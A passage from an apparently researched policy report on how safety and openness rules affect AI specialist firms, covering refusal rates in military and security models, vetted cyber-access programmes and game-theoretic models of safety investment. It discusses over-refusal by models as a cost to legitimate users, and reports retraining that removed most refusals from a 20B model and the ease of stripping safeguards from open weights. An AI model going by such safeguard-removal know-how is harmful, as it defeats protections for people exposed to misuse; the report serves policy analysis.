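The company then removed many of the refusals from its 20B model. The share of questions the model answered rose from 3.0 to 69.5 percent, though it still refused 29 percent. Its scores on other military tasks fell by an average of 2 percent. If the refusals had been limiting its other skills, those scores should have risen. FitzGerald and colleagues conclude that a military developer should do more of the training itself, including all of the later stages. In practice that means starting closer to a base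 model.

Cursor needed an open model because it wanted a strong coding model at a lower price. There is no sign that refusals were the problem. According to *XAI and Cursor Strategy to Catch Up and Beat Anthropic in Coding* (2026), the Kimi-based Composer 2.5 competes with the leading models and costs less. Since Cursor did most of the training, it probably shaped the model's behavior more than Moonshot did.

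Cursor may not need such a starting point for much longer. *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026 and that Cursor has told two US House committees it will explore phasing out Chinese open models. A specialist firm without an owner like SpaceX could not easily replace those models with its own.

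Neither company clearly starts from a true base model. Researchers do, as the Llama and Qwen experiments show, and some firms may do so without announcing it. The public evidence suggests that specialist firms need capable open weights, and that some also need weights with fewer refusals, but it doesn't show that they need base models.

### What three rules would cost one specialist

Suppose a security firm with $20 million in annual sales starts from an open base model, and its software completes 500,000 tasks a year. Running the open model costs $3.99 a task and a comparable closed model would cost $13.41, the averages that 凤凰网 reported for GLM-5.3 and Claude Fable 5 on software engineering. The firm then pays about $2.0 million a year for its model and would pay $6.7 million for the closed one. Three possible rules would affect it differently:

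| Rule | What the specialist loses | Who gains customers | Do incumbent labs keep their own base models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every released model must have a set level of safeguards | Base models and aligned models that rarely refuse | Closed labs that offer vetted access | Yes, for internal use |
| Nobody may publish a base model | New base models | Open developers that sell custom versions, and closed labs | Yes, for internal use |
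| The specialist must add and test safeguards | No input, but it pays for the work | Larger specialists, and sellers of filters and tests | Yes |

The safeguard requirement could cost the firm the most. A base model would fail it unless the law made an exception. If the firm had to switch to a closed lab, its costs would rise by $4.7 million, or 24 percent of sales, and the lab could raise its price once the open alternative was gone. The lab could meet the requirement by adding filters to its public model. If the law applied only to public releases, the lab could also sell a less restricted version to customers it had vetted.

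A ban on publishing base models would do less damage, because the firm could retrain the aligned version, though EdgeRunner's results suggest that some refusals would survive the retraining. Copies of older base models would stay online, but they would fall further behind each year. Specialists can start only from published models, whereas incumbent labs can start from any stage of their own training. OpenAI, for example, has trained a series of Cyber models to be better at security work and to refuse less of it.

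A duty to add and test safeguards would not restrict which model the specialist uses. If two engineers and some outside testing cost $500,000 a year, the specialist would spend 2.5 percent of its $20 million in sales on them, compared with 0.25 percent for a rival with $200 million in sales. The duty would apply however little the firm had trained the model, unlike the EU's one-third rule. But it would let the firm choose safeguards that suit its customers, such as identity checks instead of refusals.

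The tests would need to count wrongful refusals as well as harmful answers, as Campbell and colleagues recommend. Otherwise a firm could pass by refusing almost everything. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* proposes judging a request by how much the answer would contribute to an attack, how much harm could follow, how complex the task is, how much the answer would help a defender, and how often legitimate users make such requests. A specialist probably knows the last two better than the original developer does.

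### Vetted access to closed models

Closed labs offer security firms another way around refusals. They check who a customer is and then relax the safeguards. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers:

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
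| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests, developing attack tools | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized | Tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations with authority to test them | 25 | None |

A small testing firm without major industry credentials can qualify for the Red Team tier if it has a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and evidence of recent work. It must also attest to background checks and controls on its devices. A six-month-old start-up could still qualify with a recent credit for discovering a vulnerability. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for the Specialized tier.

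The programme is much less open to firms that want to sell a product. By default, members may use the models only for their own organisation's security. With separate approval, a firm's staff can use Claude to do security work for clients, who receive only finished results that the staff have reviewed. A firm in the Defense tier can also sell a product if its customers cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model. A consultancy can work within these terms, but a company that wants to sell a chat assistant to penetration testers still needs open weights or another supplier.

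Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw members' access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. It normally keeps members' data to watch for misuse, with some exemptions for internal use. A change in access could seriously hurt firms such as Escape, a security company that describes offensive tools as "the whole platform" and joined the programme to use frontier models in its research.

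OpenAI expanded a similar programme in April 2026 to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The company wrote in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It also warned that it might place limits on customers who don't let it keep data or who reach its models through another company's platform. The second limit could affect specialist firms directly, because their customers use the model through the firms' own products.

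OpenAI's current programme, Daybreak, has one level for defensive work and another for simulated attacks. OpenAI asks applicants for identification and details of their professional use (*Request Daybreak Access*). Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that the company's newest security model, GPT-6 Cyber, went first to a small group of approved customers in November. Flynn (2026) writes in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* that Google's Fairwind Program is for governments and trusted partners. Shao reports that Google has begun to offer vetted defenders Gemini 4 Argon without its cybersecurity restrictions.

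The labs that grant this access also compete for security customers. GPT-6 Cyber is OpenAI's fourth security model of 2026, and the company hired a chief revenue officer from the security software industry. Shao cites a Gartner forecast that spending on AI cybersecurity will nearly double to $51.3 billion this year. OpenAI has also committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for organisations that protect essential services, according to its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*. The money helps those organisations but may draw them away from specialists that cannot match the subsidy.

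To get a product approved, a specialist has to tell Anthropic what the product does, who uses it and how customers interact with it. A firm would normally keep some of this from a competitor. A lab could use the information to favour its own products, though the application form isn't evidence that any lab has done so. Antitrust conditions could reduce the risk, for example by requiring labs to separate the staff who review applications from those who design products.

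All three programmes are for cybersecurity, so they do not help a firm that trains soldiers or develops vaccines. None of them provides the weights, so a customer that has to keep its data on its own hardware may be unable to use the programmes.

### The safety case for limiting base models

The case for limits starts with the ability of less restricted models to find and exploit software flaws. Shao reports that researchers using GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser and developed working attacks for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers. The Linux figure was more than five times that of a July study with an earlier OpenAI model. An attacker with a base model of similar ability and the means to train it further could do the same work without a filter, a log or an account that somebody could close.

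Restricting access to a model gives defenders time to act before attackers can use it. Anthropic's Project Glasswing let organisations that protect critical software use its Mythos models before the public could. They found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). Software owners need time to repair that many flaws, and publishing the weights of an equally capable model would give attackers access as soon as defenders.

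When Anthropic announced an expansion of Glasswing, it said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards robust enough for a general release. Anthropic reached that conclusion even though a closed lab can filter every request, so it is hard to see how a developer could justify publishing an equally capable base model with no safeguards.

Campbell and colleagues object that attackers can use unaligned tools while defenders face refusals. These refusals do hinder defenders who cannot get vetted access. But the objection is strongest when the unaligned tools are as good as the restricted ones, and Barry estimated that open models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. That gap would disappear if frontier developers published their base models.

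Another objection is that banning base models achieves little while people can cheaply strip the safeguards from aligned ones. An attacker with little skill would probably prefer a stripped model because it already follows instructions. This objection is convincing for current models and suggests that banning only base models would be a weak safety measure. It could become less convincing if researchers develop safeguards that resist fine-tuning. Publishing the base version alongside the protected one would make those safeguards pointless, since attackers could start from the base.

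There is also an economic reason not to leave the choice to developers and specialists. A specialist loses money when its model wrongly refuses a customer, so it has a strong incentive to fix the problem. If someone uses published weights to attack a hospital, most of the loss falls on the hospital and its patients, who had no say in the release. Developers and specialists will therefore tend to give too little weight to misuse, even if they are careful about their own customers.

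Safety rules need not ban every base model, because the danger depends on what a model can do. A small base model that writes passable fiction adds very little danger. The rules could restrict only models that reach a set level of ability in tests of fields such as cybersecurity or biology. Developers could license stronger base models to firms they have checked, though the models might leak. They could also publish base models after filtering dangerous material out of the training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did. Filtered models would suit the company that makes software for novelists, but not the vaccine firm.

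## How a rule on one firm shifts work and profit to another

A rule that requires specialist firms to add safeguards also affects the company whose model they build on. If that company knows that every specialist must meet a set standard before selling anything, it can do less safety work and leave the rest to them. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses game theory to work out when this would happen, which firm would gain money and which would lose it.

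### The fine-tuning game

The game has two firms. The general developer, G, trains an AI model for many uses, and the specialist, D, adapts it to one field and sells the result. *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) introduced an earlier version of the game without regulation.

Safety is a single number that starts at zero. G raises it to b₀, and D then raises it further to b₁ or leaves it where it is. The number covers any work that makes harm less likely or less severe, such as adding filters or training a model not to give dangerous answers. Customers pay more for a safer product, so revenue is r × b₁. G receives a share s of the revenue and D receives the rest. Each firm's profit is its share minus the cost of its own work:

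G's profit = s·r·b₁ − c₀·b₀²

D's profit = (1 − s)·r·b₁ − c₁·(b₁ − b₀)²

The constants c₀ and c₁ set how expensive safety work is for each firm. Cost rises with the square of effort, so doubling a firm's safety work quadruples its cost. If c₀ and c₁ are equal, the two firms reach a given level of safety at the lowest total cost when each does half the work.

Without regulation, each firm adds safety until a little more would cost as much as the firm's share of the revenue it brings in. G stops at b₀ = s·r/2c₀, and D then adds (1 − s)r/2c₁, whatever level G chose. Each firm ignores the revenue that its work earns for the other, so together they add less safety than would maximise their joint profit.

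A regulator can change this by announcing a minimum g for b₀, a minimum d for b₁, or both, before either firm moves. D's best response is then:

b₁ = the larger of d and b₀ + (1 − s)r/2c₁

D follows this rule only if it does not make a loss. If G has done so little that D cannot afford to reach d, D drops out and both firms earn nothing. To keep D in business, G has to reach at least:

b₀ = d − √((1 − s)·r·d / c₁)

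If this is negative, G can do nothing. G therefore compares two plans: investing as it would without regulation, or doing the least that satisfies its own minimum and keeps D in the market. It picks the more profitable plan that the rules allow, and drops out if neither is profitable.

### A worked example

Laufer and colleagues work through a case in which r, c₀ and c₁ are all 1. They let the firms bargain over the revenue share, but fixing s at one half makes it easier to see who gains. The equations then give these results for five possible rules:

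| Rule | Safety after G (b₀) | Final safety (b₁) | G's profit | D's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Minimum of 0.49 on D | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Minimum of 1 on D | 0.29 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Minimum of 0.5 on G | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| Minimums of 0.5 on G and 1 on D | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without a rule, each firm adds 0.25. Each receives half of the revenue of 0.5 and spends 0.25² = 0.0625, which leaves 0.1875.

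Under a rule that requires D to meet a minimum safety level of 0.49, just below the 0.50 the firms already reach, G knows that D will reach 0.49 whatever G does. If G invests nothing, it saves 0.0625 in costs and loses only 0.005 in revenue, so its profit rises to 0.245. D then has to do all the work, which costs 0.49² = 0.2401, almost all of its 0.245 in revenue. The product is slightly less safe than it was without the rule.

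Laufer and colleagues call this outcome backfiring. With these numbers, it happens when the minimum on D is between 0.375 and 0.5, and it lowers safety by up to a quarter. If the minimum were below 0.375, G would lose more in revenue than it saved.

In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares the problem to a law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but puts no duty on large suppliers. The suppliers may then check less carefully, expecting the restaurants to catch any problems.

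A rule can backfire only if it is weak, meaning that the minimum it sets is no higher than the level of safety the firms would have reached anyway. A legislature can easily make this mistake by turning current good practice into a minimum standard, perhaps set a little lower so that nobody objects. To avoid it, the regulator has to know how much safety the firms would have provided without the law.

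### The two theorems

The first theorem in the 2025 paper generalizes the example. For any quadratic costs, and any division of revenue that gives both firms a share, some minimum on D alone lowers safety. The proof uses minimums just below the unregulated level, where G loses almost no revenue by relying on D's duty but saves a substantial part of its costs.

The second theorem concerns rules on both firms. Start from the unregulated levels and raise G's minimum by a small amount e and D's by 2e, so that each firm has to add e more than before. Safety goes up, and both firms earn more. G's profit, for example, changes by:

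s·r·e − c₀·e²

When e is small, the first term is larger than the second. In the worked example, e = 0.25 gives the largest gain and produces the minimums of 0.5 and 1 in the table's last row.

The firms could not reach that outcome just by promising it. Suppose they agreed and G kept its word by investing 0.5. D would earn 0.25 by adding the promised 0.5 but 0.3125 by adding only 0.25, so it would break the promise. G would be left with 0.125, less than it earned before the agreement. G can foresee this, so it never makes the extra investment. A legal minimum solves the problem by preventing D from backing out. Economists call this a commitment device. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why companies sometimes ask for regulation, because in the model both firms would pay something to have the minimum.

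### Who gains from which rule

Raising a weak minimum on D above 0.5 restores the lost safety but not D's profit. At a minimum of 0.51, the product is safer than without regulation, but D earns nothing because G does only enough work to keep D from leaving. G is better off than without regulation at any minimum on D from 0.375 to about 1.78. Incumbent labs that expected this result would have good reason to prefer duties on specialists to duties on themselves.

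A minimum of 1 on D alone produces the same safety as the combined rule, so a regulator who looked only at the safety of the finished product would see no difference between them. But with the minimum on D alone, G earns 0.414 and D earns nothing, whereas each earns 0.25 under the combined rule. The combined rule therefore leaves D, the specialist, better off than having no rule, while the minimum on D alone removes its reason to enter the market.

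A minimum on G alone has the opposite effect. D still adds 0.25, but to a safer starting point that it did not pay for. D's profit rises by two-thirds, and G's profit falls by a third. This rule cannot backfire in the model, but it produces less safety than the combined rule because it does not require D to do more.

The three American state laws only loosely resemble a rule on G alone, because they mostly require disclosure and set no minimum level of safety. The EU's duties to test AI models and reduce risk are closer to the minimums in Laufer's model. Laufer writes that the model does not measure any existing law.

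### What happens if the firms can bargain

The transfer of profit to G depends partly on holding the revenue share fixed. In the paper's version of the example, the firms agree on the share, s, after they learn of the rule but before they invest. Laufer and colleagues first assume that the firms choose the share that maximises their total profit. With the minimum of 0.49 on D, G's share rises from 50 to about 88 percent. G then invests 0.245 and earns 0.37. Safety still ends at 0.49, and D's profit is exactly zero.

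No specialist would willingly sign that contract, because it maximises the firms' total profit without regard to how they divide it. Under a Nash bargain, a standard alternative, the firms choose the share that maximises the product of their two profits. For the same rule, the equations give G a share of about 25.5 percent, and each firm earns about 0.125. G still invests nothing and safety is still 0.49, but the weak rule now costs both firms a third of their profit.

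A specialist with bargaining power can therefore make the general developer share the loss. A large customer of a closed lab might be able to do this, but a start-up that pays the lab's published price per token probably could not, so the fixed-share example describes the start-up's position better.

### Adding performance to the model

Most customers buy AI for its performance, which a game with safety as its only attribute leaves out. In the final version of the paper, published under the same title, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026) let both firms invest in performance as well as safety. In their example, specialists in healthcare, law and finance all build on one general AI model, and setting a single minimum safety level for the three specialists lowers safety in all three fields.

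They then simulated the game with one specialist, equal costs and an even split of revenue, trying 105,651 combinations of minimums. Some combinations lowered safety, some raised both firms' profits, and the strictest made the firms abandon the product. A further 49,686 simulations varied the revenue share and tested three ways of bargaining over it: maximising total profit, the product of the two profits, or the profit of the firm that earned less. Under all three, some minimums lowered safety, but only modestly and in a narrow range, while a wider range benefited both firms. Total profit was highest with minimums of 0.5 on G and 1 on D, as in the simpler game.

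The results also depend on whether safety work makes performance harder to achieve, as the studies of the safety tax found for some models. In simulations in the first version of the paper, a minimum safety requirement on D alone led G to put all its effort into performance and leave safety to D. If only G faced a minimum and safety and performance conflicted strongly, G worked on safety and D on performance. When safety work made performance easier to achieve and both firms faced minimums, they exceeded them.

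Laufer and colleagues proved more general versions of both theorems in a second draft. Regulation can backfire whenever the conflict between safety and performance is mild enough that each firm would invest in both without it. Rules that benefit both firms exist under the same condition, except when the two goals reinforce each other very strongly. In those cases the market may already give the firms enough reason to invest.

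The theorems show that harmful and helpful rules both exist in the model, but not how common either kind is in practice. The numbers in the examples are calculated from round parameters chosen for convenience, not from data on AI companies.

### Competition among general developers

In the worked example, G can stop investing in safety because D has no other supplier. Suppose a second general developer offers D the same revenue share but a model with safety of 0.1. Under the minimum of 0.49, D would need to add only 0.39 and would earn 0.093 instead of 0.005. The new supplier would earn 0.235, so it would have reason to make the offer. G would have to match it or lose D as a customer.

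Specialists can already choose among several closed labs and many open-weight developers, which makes the extreme result less likely. But a firm that has tuned one model and tested its product around it may accept some decline in safety before switching, because it would have to repeat that work with another model. It also has to notice the decline, which is difficult when a closed lab does not disclose how much safety work it did. Laufer and colleagues leave the case of several general developers to future research.

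### Enforcement and customers' demand for safety

The game assumes that D always obeys the rule or leaves the market. If D might break the rule, G takes a risk by investing nothing. D would then earn 0.005 by meeting the minimum of 0.49 but 0.0625 by stopping at 0.25, so it would break the rule unless it expected penalties of at least 0.058. If G expected D to cheat, it would go back to investing 0.25, and the outcome would be the same as without regulation. The outcome is worst if G relies on the rule and D ignores it, because safety then falls to 0.25, half its original level.

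Another assumption is that customers pay for safety. This is plausible for a hospital that wants accurate summaries of its patients' notes, but much less plausible for misuse, which mostly harms people other than the customer. If customers would pay nothing for a type of safety, neither firm would invest in it without a rule, so a minimum standard could not make matters worse. The finding that a minimum standard can backfire is therefore more relevant to everyday product faults than to the catastrophic risks that the American state laws target.

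G's incentive to invest in safety also depends on how D pays it. Under a revenue share, G earns more when D's product sells better. If G charged a fixed licence fee instead, D's sales wouldn't affect its income, and it would have no commercial reason to invest in safety beyond what was needed to attract customers. Closed labs mostly charge by the token, which falls between the two because a safer product that sells more also uses more tokens.

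### Competition among specialists

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a market with one general developer and at least two competing specialists. The developer first pays for safety training, then negotiates an access fee with each specialist. The specialists can then pay for more training and decide how much to sell. Accidents such as bad legal advice from a travel agency's chatbot cost the specialists money. Extra safety data reduces those accidents, but with diminishing returns.

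In Tsoy's model, minimum safety rules do not backfire but raise investment, whether they apply to the general developer or to the specialists. Tsoy attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' result to their model's simpler cost function and its lack of direct competition and fee negotiation. The two models differ in several ways, so it is hard to say which difference matters most, but backfiring clearly depends on more than the order in which the firms move. Tsoy's model also excludes catastrophic risks.

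In Tsoy's model, specialists tend to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. The general developer may spend too little, since it receives only part of the profit its work creates for the specialists. Strict rules reduce profits, which could slow AI adoption or drive the general developer out of the market.

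Tsoy's equations also show how a rule can move profit from one specialist to another. With two specialists, firm 1 sells:

q₁ = (2 − t − 2k₁ + t·k₂) / (4 − t²)

Here k₁ and k₂ are the firms' costs per unit, and t measures how similar their products are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. A firm's profit before fixed costs is proportional to the square of its sales. Suppose t is 0.8 and both firms have costs of 0.4. If a rule raises only firm 1's cost to 0.45, its profit falls by 26 percent and firm 2's rises by 11 percent. If the rule raises both firms' costs to 0.45, each firm's profit falls by 16 percent.

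A rival's exemption can therefore hurt a specialist more than the duty itself does. Under the EU's one-third rule, a firm that heavily retrains an open model may take on a provider's duties while a competitor with a lightly tuned model does not. The calculation applies only to costs that grow with sales, such as human review of answers. A one-time audit fee would reduce the firm's profit but not its sales, unless it made the firm leave the market.

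### When the general model is free

Neither model describes a developer that gives its weights away and collects little from the specialists who use them. We can still infer from the fine-tuning game's equations what might happen if G's share is close to zero, but Laufer and colleagues do not report these inferences as results.

If G receives 2 percent of the revenue in the worked example instead of half, then without a rule G raises safety to only 0.01 and D brings it to 0.50. A minimum on D can reduce safety only if it is set between 0.495 and 0.5, and then by at most 1 percent, because G has so little work to withdraw. D earns about 0.25, more than under an even split, although it does nearly all the safety work.

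Rules on the general developer, G, are much harder to meet when it receives a small share of the revenue. With half of the revenue, G could stay in the market under a minimum of up to 0.68 on itself, but with 2 percent the limit falls to about 0.11. The combined rule that benefited both firms in the original example would cost an open developer 0.25 and bring in 0.02, so the developer would stop publishing. The same minimums can therefore help a closed lab and its customers while ending the supply of free models.

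An open developer may have other income, as Amazon does from its cloud and Nvidia from its chips. If a safer model increases that income, the developer's effective share is higher than 2 percent and it has a reason to invest. If the income does not depend on safety, it can pay for compliance but gives the developer no reason to do more than the minimum. A small open developer without such a business has neither the added incentive nor the extra money for compliance. If it left the market, specialists could keep using the weights it had already published, although the game assumes they would immediately be left with nothing.

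The game also assumes that D can add to G's safety work but never undo it. Fine-tuning can remove safeguards, as Laufer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote, particularly when the weights are open. Some of an open developer's safety spending may therefore be wasted, which weakens the case for holding that developer to a strict safety minimum unless its safeguards can survive later training.

It is also unrealistic to assume that both firms can do the same safety work at the same cost, since only the original developer can filter the pretraining data. If safety work costs the specialist (D) four times as much as the original developer (G), the safety level without regulation is 0.31 when they share revenue equally but only 0.13 when G receives 2 percent. With G receiving 2 percent, a minimum on D above about 0.4 would drive both firms out of the market, whereas with an even split they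 could stay in with a minimum of about 1.1. Putting the duty on specialists because the original developer earns nothing from them could therefore fail for the models where specialists most need the developer's help.

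## How safety and openness rules affect entry in economic models

Both firms in the fine-tuning game are already in the market, so its results do not cover new entrants. Other economists have modelled entry, or a developer's choice of how open to make its AI model. Their work suggests that a safety rule can help or hurt new firms, depending on how much of the burden falls on the incumbent.

### Lighter scrutiny as an advantage for new firms

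A new AI company usually has less data than an incumbent lab, but regulators and journalists also scrutinize it less. Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2024) worked out in *Safety vs. Performance* how far this lighter scrutiny can make up for having less data.

Their model has an incumbent and an entrant, and each trains a simple statistical model (a linear regression) on its own examples. Every example has one answer that is best for performance and another that is best for safety. Each company decides what share of its examples to label with the safety answer. A larger share makes its model safer but less useful. Both companies must keep safety violations below a limit to protect their reputations, and the incumbent's limit is stricter. Customers choose whichever model performs better, so the entrant succeeds if its model performs at least as well as the incumbent's.

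Suppose the incumbent has unlimited data and labels a share s of it for safety. Its performance still falls short of the best possible by:

G = s² × L

Here L measures how much the safety answers differ from the performance answers. An entrant with no safety limit labels everything for performance, and its own shortfall shrinks as its number of examples, N, grows. Leaving out constants, the shortfall is N^(−ν), so the entrant catches up when:

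N = G^(−1/ν)

This number is finite, so the entrant can match a rival with unlimited data. It also depends heavily on the incumbent's safety effort. Jagadeesan and colleagues use ν = 0.34, an estimate from real language models. With this value, if the incumbent's safety share fell from 10 to 5 percent, G would fall to a quarter of its previous value and the entrant would need about 59 times as much data.

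An incumbent with limited data gains less and less from adding more, because its safety labels increasingly hold back its performance. If an incumbent that started with little data collects ten times as much, an entrant without a safety limit also needs ten times as much. The entrant needs only about 5.6 times as much if the incumbent started with a medium amount, and hardly any more if the incumbent already had a great deal.

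The advantage shrinks quickly if a rule makes the entrant safer as well. The data the entrant needs then depends on D, the difference between the two companies' shortfalls if both had unlimited data. As D shrinks, the data needed grows in proportion to D^(−2.94) while D is large, and to D^(−3.94) once D is small. Suppose the incumbent labels 10 percent of its data for safety and a new rule raises the entrant's share from 5 to 9 percent. The entrant then needs roughly 400 times as much data as before to match an incumbent with unlimited data. If both have to meet the same limit, no finite amount is enough to match that incumbent, but to match one with limited data, the entrant would need only as much data as the incumbent has.

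A uniform safety minimum can therefore hurt new firms without affecting an incumbent that already meets it to protect its reputation. Stricter limits for large companies alone would instead favor new firms. The American state laws are stricter for large companies, but mostly in requiring them to disclose more, which need not make their models perform worse. Any advantage this gives new firms is probably small.

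This kind of help reduces safety, because the entrant wins customers by committing more violations. Jagadeesan and colleagues warn of a race to the bottom. They also leave open whether the entrant would survive, and its advantage could disappear once it grew large enough to attract the same scrutiny as the incumbent.

The model's most doubtful assumption is that customers care only about performance, whereas in the fine-tuning game they also pay for safety. The model also assumes that safety conflicts with performance, which is uncertain because the safety tax varies so much between AI models. Without that conflict, lighter scrutiny would not help the entrant at all. The closed labs that face the most scrutiny also had the best-performing models in late 2026, so any benefit rivals get from lighter scrutiny has not outweighed the closed labs' other advantages.

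### A required degree of openness

Some rules reward openness instead of safety, as the EU's open-source exemption does. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) adapts the fine-tuning game to study such rules. A regulator announces a required degree of openness, θ, between 0 and 1, and a penalty, p, for a developer that falls short. The developer and a specialist agree on how to split the revenue. The developer then chooses how open to make its model, and the specialist decides how much to improve it.

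Openness makes fine-tuning cheaper for the specialist but leaves it with more of the cost of running the model. The developer saves on running costs but has to document and release the model. It also gives up licence revenue in exchange for a better reputation. Under the paper's profit equations, it keeps the model closed instead of opening it just enough to comply if:

p < (δ − c) × α₀ − {[(1 − θ) × (δ − c) + θ × ε] × α₁ − θ × α₀}

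The first term is what the developer earns from a closed model before the penalty, and the part in braces is what it earns by opening the model to θ. A closed model stays at its original performance, α₀, because the specialist can hardly fine-tune it. If the model is opened, the specialist improves its performance to α₁. The developer's share of licence revenue is δ, the gain in reputation per unit of performance is ε, and the running cost per unit of performance is c.

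One of the paper's examples has a weak model with α₀ = 0.1, ε = 0.1 and c = 0.01. If δ stays at one half, the equations give these results:

| Required openness | Penalty | Developer's choice | Final performance | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Stays closed | 0.10 | 0.049 | 0.050 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | Stays closed and pays | 0.10 | 0.039 | 0.050 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | Opens to 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.034 | 0.144 |
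| 0.9 | 0.02 | Stays closed and pays | 0.10 | 0.029 | 0.050 |
| 0.9 | 0.06 | Withdraws the model | – | 0 | 0 |

A small penalty costs the developer money without making the model more open. Raising the penalty from 0.01 to 0.02 leads the developer to increase the model's openness to 0.5, and the specialist's profit almost triples. But if the regulator also raises the required openness to 0.9, the developer goes back to paying the penalty. At that required openness, a penalty of 0.06 drives the developer out of the market, leaving the specialist with no model to build on.

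The developer and the specialist can both gain if they renegotiate. If θ is 0.5, the penalty is 0.03 and the developer receives all the remaining licence revenue, the developer earns 0.072 and the specialist earns 0.080. Qiu and colleagues find that both firms gain only for weak models, which need the specialist's improvements. When the model is strong, requiring openness at most moves profit from the developer to the specialist.

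The formula also shows that getting a developer to open a better model takes a larger penalty, because the developer gives up more by opening it. The EU's exemption, by contrast, stops rewarding openness once a model poses systemic risk.

The biggest weakness of Qiu and colleagues' model for questions about entry is that it includes only one developer, so it cannot be used to predict whether new developers would enter. It also leaves out the effects of rivalry. In practice, a closed lab might open a model because a rival had done so, or a specialist might leave for the rival. The model does suggest that openness helps new specialists, since a firm that expects to earn 0.144 can afford a higher entry cost than one that expects 0.050.

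### When a rival developer arrives later

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025; revised November 2026) adds a second developer. In the first period, only the incumbent's model is available. The incumbent sets a high or low fee and decides how open to be, and a specialist decides how much work to put into adapting the model. In the second period, an entrant offers a comparable model at the low fee, and the specialist chooses between the two models.

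The incumbent's openness has two opposite effects. It encourages the specialist to use the model and gain experience that makes staying cheaper. But published tools and documentation also make it easier to adapt the entrant's model. The specialist stays with the incumbent if:

k × Q₁ ≥ η₁

Here Q₁ is the specialist's adaptation work in the first period, k is how strongly that experience reduces later costs, and η₁ is the incumbent's openness in the first period. In the paper's main example, openness can range from 0 to 1.5 and the two possible fees are 0.5 and 2.5. The incumbent's best strategy changes with k:

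| Value of k | First-period fee | First-period openness | Specialist's second-period supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.192 | 2.5 | 1.5 | Entrant |
| 0.192 to 0.237 | 2.5 | 0.32 to 0.42 | Incumbent |
| 0.237 to 0.267 | 0.5 | 1.14 to 1.5 | Incumbent |

When experience matters little, the incumbent expects to lose the specialist, so it opens its model fully and charges as much as it can in the meantime. When experience matters more, it opens the model less in order to keep the specialist. At the highest values of k, openness helps the incumbent because, combined with a low fee, it leads the specialist to do so much work on the incumbent's model that leaving is no longer worthwhile.

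A law requiring full openness would make that last strategy fail, because the incumbent could no longer keep the specialist and would have no reason to charge a low fee in the first period. At k = 0.26, the specialist's adaptation work falls by 42 percent in the first period and rises by 4 percent in the second. Total welfare (all profits plus the benefit to consumers) falls by about 3 percent. Xu and colleagues call this an "openness trap".

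The trap seems to depend on narrow conditions. In this example, it exists only when k is between about 0.257 and 0.267, at the very top of the range studied. Elsewhere in that range, the law either changes nothing or raises welfare. The trap also disappears if even a little of the specialist's experience is useful with the entrant's model.

The assumption about fees is harder to accept for open-weight models. Xu and colleagues leave out specialists that run a model themselves or buy access to it from another host. If full openness includes the weights, a specialist facing a fee of 2.5 could go to a host such as Together AI, so the incumbent could not raise its price much. The trap is more plausible when a law requires a closed developer to publish tools and documentation but lets it keep the weights private.

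In an earlier version of the paper, the newcomers were specialists. According to Qiu and colleagues' summary, early specialists fine-tuned less at intermediate levels of openness, to compete better with later ones. The developer, the specialists and consumers all ended up worse off than with a closed model. At some levels, more openness can therefore discourage the firms it is supposed to help.

### How a compliance cost can keep a developer out

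Xu and colleagues also consider an entrant that must pay a fixed cost to enter. The incumbent can keep the entrant out by limiting openness. If the incumbent publishes little, the specialist finds the entrant's model harder to adapt and uses it less, so the entrant can't recover its entry cost. The incumbent can then charge the high fee in the second period as well. In the main example, this happens when the entry cost is between about 2.8 and 7.0.

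The paper does not cover compliance costs, but a fixed one would add to the cost of entry. If k is 0.1 and the entry cost is 2, the incumbent opens fully, the entrant comes in, and the specialist pays a fee of 0.5 in the second period. If a safety law then adds a compliance cost of 1 for any new developer, the incumbent reduces its openness from 1.5 to about 0.07, the entrant stays out, and the specialist's fee rises to 2.5.

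With a fully open incumbent, the entrant would have earned 7.0 before paying these costs and could easily have afforded the extra 1. The law keeps the entrant out only because the higher cost makes it worthwhile for the incumbent to become less open. A study that compared compliance costs with entrants' expected profits but treated the incumbent's behaviour as fixed would miss this effect.

Requiring full openness would bring the entrant back, and in this example it raises welfare even after subtracting the entry cost. An openness rule can therefore offset some of a safety rule's harm to entry. This result depends on the incumbent announcing its second-period fee in advance and keeping to it. An annual contract might ensure this, but an ordinary price list would not.

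### Open models as an alternative to closed ones

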